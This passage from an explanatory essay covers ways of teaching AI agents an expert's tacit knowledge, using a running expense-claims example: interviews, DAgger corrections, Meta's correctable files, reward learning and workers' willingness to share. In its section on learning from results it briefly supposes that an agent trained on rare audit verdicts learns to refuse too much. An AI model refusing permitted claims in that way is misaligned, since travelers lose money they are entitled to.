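Recordings don't establish what the clerk is trying to achieve, what her manager told her or whether her decisions were right. To learn more, a company can ask her about her work, have her correct the agent, and check how decisions turned out.

### Asking the expert

Suppose again that the clerk approved over-limit bills only for the sales team's trade fairs. Asking whether she would approve the same bill for an engineer can show whether the team mattered. Having her decide an altered case is safer than relying on her account of her reasons. If five features always occur together, five questions that each change one feature will usually show which ones matter.

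Questions also reveal information that the recordings don't contain. If someone asks the clerk why she waited before clicking "Approve", she will mention the phone call with the manager. The company then knows that the manager's answer decides such cases, but not what he will answer next month. An agent that can contact him may match the clerk every time. Without that contact, an agent will do no better on bills that look alike than one trained only to copy the recordings, no matter how thoroughly the company has interviewed the clerk.

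*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report from a Shanghai software company and Tongji University, describes a commercial platform that combines work records with interviews. For each case, the platform stores the context, the cues the practitioner noticed, the judgment, the action, the limits on their authority and the outcome. If something is missing, such as the measurement behind a diagnosis, someone looks for the record of it or asks the practitioner. The platform stores these accounts separately from reasons proposed by a model, so a model's guess about the trade fair couldn't be mistaken for the clerk's own explanation.

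The company tested the platform on 177 professional questions, using material from 20 practitioners in fields such as accounting, health care and mediation. A language model scored the answers out of 100.

| What the agent could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the practitioner | 70.63 |
| The practitioner's original files | 79.75 |
| Rules, cases and procedures that the platform drew from those files | 89.58 |

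The original files already included the interviews, so the last gain of almost ten points came from organizing the material rather than from asking questions. One mediator of workplace injury disputes supplied only two interview files, and access to them raised the agent's score from 73.34 to 80.80. This is some evidence that interviews help, but it covers only eight questions and compares interviews with no material at all. It doesn't show what interviews would add for a company that already has recordings.

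The scores are also open to doubt. The company sells the platform, and the language model rated the platform's answer highest on 176 of the 177 questions. Such a consistent preference may partly reflect the answers' tidy structure. In the review records for eight practitioners, people had also finished verifying only 9 of 818 candidate entries.

Two interviews at Siemens seem to have helped a lot in building an AI agent to draw useful plots of engineering simulations. In *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) describe interviewing a simulation expert and a data visualization expert for 60 to 90 minutes each, partly by discussing example tasks. The simulation expert's rules began with checking whether the results had converged, meaning they had settled at a stable value. The visualization expert advised showing no more than two variables on a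 plot of the simulation's history, with dashed lines for any that had not converged. The researchers turned firm rules into code and put looser design advice into the model's instructions.

Twelve evaluators rated plots for five engineering scenarios from 0 to 3. The agent with the experts' rules averaged 2.60, compared with 0.85 for a model that had only manuals and code examples. In a separate comparison, an engineer drew a convergence plot by hand and used solid lines for everything, an omission that a model trained to imitate that engineer would have copied.

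The experts could state these rules readily, so the rules were what Collins called relational tacit knowledge. But the experts had not stated everything they knew. One expert's plot showed that an unusual battery design used aluminum for most of its parts and had no battery glue, whereas the agent could not detect outliers. The agent also had extra software for sorting requests and running checks, so the interviews may not explain the whole improvement.

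More ambitious plans are still proposals. In *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, Yuan (2026) suggests recording, over long periods, experts' early sense that something is going wrong, and having the experts check how the system interprets it. In *AI Expert Twin*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe interviews with a master jade carver and recordings of the carver, which they hope to turn into a model of the carver's decisions, such as when to pause. They have not completed the model or tested a tutor based on it with learners.

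### Correcting the agent

An interview covers only the cases that someone thinks to ask about. An agent at work will reach others, including some that its own mistakes create, and the clerk can show it what she would do there. DAgger, which Ross and colleagues proposed to limit the buildup of errors, collects such corrections in rounds:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first copy on the recordings.
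2. Let the copy do the task. The expert may take some of the steps in early rounds, so that the copy doesn't spend all its time in situations that only a beginner would reach.
3. For every situation that came up, have the expert give the action she would have taken.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, and train a new copy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the copy that does best on separate test cases.

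Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. More laps from a human expert did not improve an ordinary clone, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from the clone's mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the copy never fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. An ordinary clone that ended up right against an obstacle often stayed stuck, while copies trained with DAgger learned to get free.

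The guarantee for DAgger is, apart from a small constant,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + u·T·ε

T is still the number of steps, but ε is now how often the copy departs from the expert in situations the copy itself reaches. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose ε is 1 percent and a task has 50 steps. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 2, the extra cost is at most 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 25 for ordinary cloning. But if a mistake can spoil the whole task, as an irreversible payment might, u could be as large as 50, which would bring the bound back to 25.

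Corrections also don't show why the expert disagrees. If the clerk overrules the agent because of a phone call and only clicks "Refuse", the correction leaves out the call, just as the recording does. The manager approves 70 percent of the identical-looking bills, so ε for those bills can't fall below 30 percent unless the agent can find out his answer.

Researchers have adapted DAgger for language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that agents drift further from the situations in their demonstrations as a task goes on. In its method, the student model starts the task and an expert model finishes it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes training small software-engineering agents by switching between student and teacher from turn to turn.

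A teacher model can label any number of steps, but the clerk's time is limited. If the agent handles 100 claims of 20 steps each per round and she needs five seconds to label each step, one round takes her almost three hours, and 15 rounds take about 42. A company could save much of that time by having her review only the decisions that matter.

### Meta's correctable files

Meta (2026) described such a system in September, while its screen recording was suspended. The company built an agent for one area of compliance, where experts' assessments had taken days of research. The agent relies on more than 200 text files that set out the company's positions and define its terms. Separate files, called recipes, list the steps of an analysis. The agent pauses at set points so that an expert can check its reasoning. It also refers a question to the expert when the evidence supports more than one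 defensible reading.

When an expert corrects the agent, Meta's system first checks whether the agent could have reached the right answer from its files. If so, the recipe needs fixing. If not, the files lack some knowledge. If experts disagree with one another, the system flags the question for them to discuss. Meta first tried sorting corrections by their form, but this failed because an expert who supplies a fact may be exposing a bad recipe.

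AI agents then draft a small edit. Another agent, which hasn't seen the reasons for the edit, looks for problems. The corrected agent has to handle the original case again and pass tests based on other cases. Finally, an expert approves the edit, and the original case becomes one of the tests.

This resembles the ripple-down rules that pathologists wrote for interpreting laboratory results. In both systems, an expert corrects a wrong conclusion about a real case. A ripple-down correction changes only the rule that failed, while a new sentence in one of Meta's files may affect every case that uses the file. The agent might then apply the clerk's trade fair explanation to the $900 suite as well, and the tests would catch this only if they included a similar bill. The advantage of Meta's format is that a correction can refer to things that aren't on the screen, for example by telling the agent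 to ask the manager.

Meta reports that experts rated the agent's work useful almost all the time and that assessments took minutes instead of days. However, it does not report the number of cases or a comparison with an agent that lacked the corrections. It also reports zero regressions, meaning that no edit broke something that had worked before, but this partly reflects the process, which sends back any edit that fails the regression tests.

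Escalation also works only if the agent recognizes that a case is ambiguous. This is easy when a hotel bill is over the limit, but much harder when a $180 bill is odd only because the traveler was on vacation.

### Learning from results

Corrections teach an agent to do what the expert would do, so they can't fix mistakes that the expert also makes. To fix those mistakes, the company needs to know how decisions turned out.

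Behavior cloning makes every recorded action more likely. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions, and training adjusts its settings θ to increase

Σ (r − b) · log p(action | situation ; θ)

Here r is the result of an attempt and b is the average result. Actions that lead to better-than-average results become more likely, and those that lead to worse results become less likely.

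Suppose that when a receipt is missing, a clerk writes to the traveler 90 percent of the time and checks the company card statement the other 10 percent. Audits later show that writing leads to the right decision in 80 percent of cases and checking the statement in 95 percent. An agent that copies how often she does each will be right 81.5 percent of the time. Reward training can shift the agent towards checking the statement until it is right about 95 percent of the time, which is better than the clerk it learned from.

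Deleting the recordings that ended badly would achieve much less. The clerk would still write to the traveler in about 88 percent of the remaining recordings, because that usually works, and an agent trained to copy those recordings would be right in 81.7 percent of cases. To do better, the agent has to try the alternatives and keep adjusting. If the clerk had never checked a card statement, the agent would have to discover that method by experimenting, which is risky with real claims.

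*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* points out that feedback on results is also sparse. If a task takes 318 steps and ends in a wrong payment, the result doesn't show which step caused it, whereas a teacher can comment on every step.

In an office, results may also be rare and late. Of every 1,000 hotel bills, the clerk approves 15 that are over the limit. If auditors check a tenth of approved claims, the company gets one or two verdicts on these exceptions, perhaps months later. Collecting 100 verdicts would take about 67,000 bills, and the policy might change in the meantime. Wrong refusals may never be discovered, because some travelers will give up on the money without complaining. An agent trained on these results could learn to refuse too much, because refusals would never appear to be mistakes.

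People sometimes disagree about what a good result is. All 12 Siemens evaluators gave the top score to the agent's plot for an electric motor, but they disagreed about one of its plots for a car battery, which averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 1.21. Those figures imply that six evaluators gave it a 3 and two gave it a 0. An agent rewarded for the average rating would learn to please the majority, who may not be the people who have to use the plot. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which Ulan uulu and colleagues used as an extra judge, gave the battery plot a 3, so relying on the model alone would have hidden the disagreement. Meta's practice of referring disputes to people is slower, but it avoids training the agent on a standard nobody has agreed to.

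### What workers are willing to share

Questions and corrections need more cooperation from the clerk than recording does, because she can process claims all day without explaining any of them. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how willing people are to share such explanations. Sixty-one professionals worked through a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. They explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A model then extracted reusable knowledge from this material, and the participants decided whether an organization could use it.

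In one group, 30 of 31 participants agreed to share their knowledge with human professionals (96.8 percent). In the other, 23 of 30 agreed to share it with AI systems (76.7 percent). Participants in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise, and five of them worried about being replaced, compared with one in the other group. They also cared more about receiving credit and being able to correct or withdraw their contributions.

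Among those who agreed to AI use, 87 percent released their written reasoning but only 65 percent released their conversations. The group was so small that this difference could be due to chance, and people were about as reluctant to let other professionals see their conversations. Still, this reluctance would be a problem for the claims office, where conversations contain much of the information that the recordings lack.

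Most participants were willing to share with AI, but none of them had a job at stake in the simulation. An employee who expects the agent to take over her work may be less willing.

A larger survey experiment found smaller effects. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 US workers one of two videos about AI at work. Only one version explained that employers can train AI on records of what their staff do. Workers who saw that version said they were less willing to document their work or give a recorded demonstration. Those who had useful information in places such as personal e-mail were about 6 percent less willing to share it. The workers only reported what they intended to do, so their actual behavior may differ.

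Seventy percent of the treated workers supported a right to sell their own data, making it their most popular remedy. In Cullen and colleagues' economic model, this right can backfire, because each worker who sells makes it easier for the company to do without the others. Collective ownership avoids the problem in the model, though the model ignores conflicts within the group. *Creating AI Coworkers*, a registered trial, instead offers employees incentives tied to the performance of the AI coworker they train.

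Whether workers can withdraw what they have shared depends on where the company keeps it. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a support worker who replaces an AI's reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The correction starts as a log entry, becomes a stored example, joins a training set, and finally influences the weights of a later model. The company can delete the log entry and the example, but it cannot reliably remove one worker's influence from the weights. Corrections in text files like Meta's are therefore easier to withdraw than corrections used for DAgger. Ekelhart and colleagues propose recording from the start who contributed what, separating workers' general methods from confidential material, and agreeing on a procedure for when someone leaves.

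### An experiment to separate the three

A company could measure what each source adds by training several agents for the same claims office, all starting from the same model and recordings.

| Agent | What it gets besides the recordings |
|---|---|
| Recordings alone | Nothing |
| Model's answers | A language model's guesses at how the clerks would answer a set of interview questions |
| Questions | The clerks' own answers to those questions |
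| Corrections | The clerks' corrections of its work on practice claims |
| Results | Auditors' verdicts on its decisions about practice claims |
| All three | The clerks' answers, their corrections and the auditors' verdicts |

The practice claims would be copies of old ones, so mistakes would do no harm. Staff would spend the same amount of time on each of the three sources, say 30 hours, because otherwise one might do better only because people had put more work into it. The agent with the model's answers is included because extra text might help even if it contains nothing new. If that agent did as well as the one with the clerks' answers, the interviews would have added nothing that the model couldn't supply.

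The company would then test every agent on 400 over-limit bills kept out of training. At 50 such bills per 1,000, an office would need to process 8,000 bills to collect them. Three experienced people would independently judge each bill, using the complete file and a note of what the manager said. The main score would cover the bills they agreed on, and the company would report the rest separately.

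Each agent could also put questions to a stand-in for the manager, who would give the manager's original answer. Each question would lower the agent's score by a few points, so that it couldn't win by asking about everything. If one agent got 60 percent of 400 bills right and another got 70 percent, the difference would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The company should still train each agent several times, because results can vary between training runs.

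A few extra cases would show whether each source had added the information it was meant to add. To test the questions, the company could take a sales team's bill for a trade fair and change only the team, from sales to engineering. If the agent with the clerks' answers did better overall but still treated the engineer's bill wrongly, its improvement probably came from something other than learning the clerks' reasons. To test the corrections, the company could start the agent partway through a claim, just after a mistake. To test the results, it could use bills on which auditors had overruled the office's usual practice.
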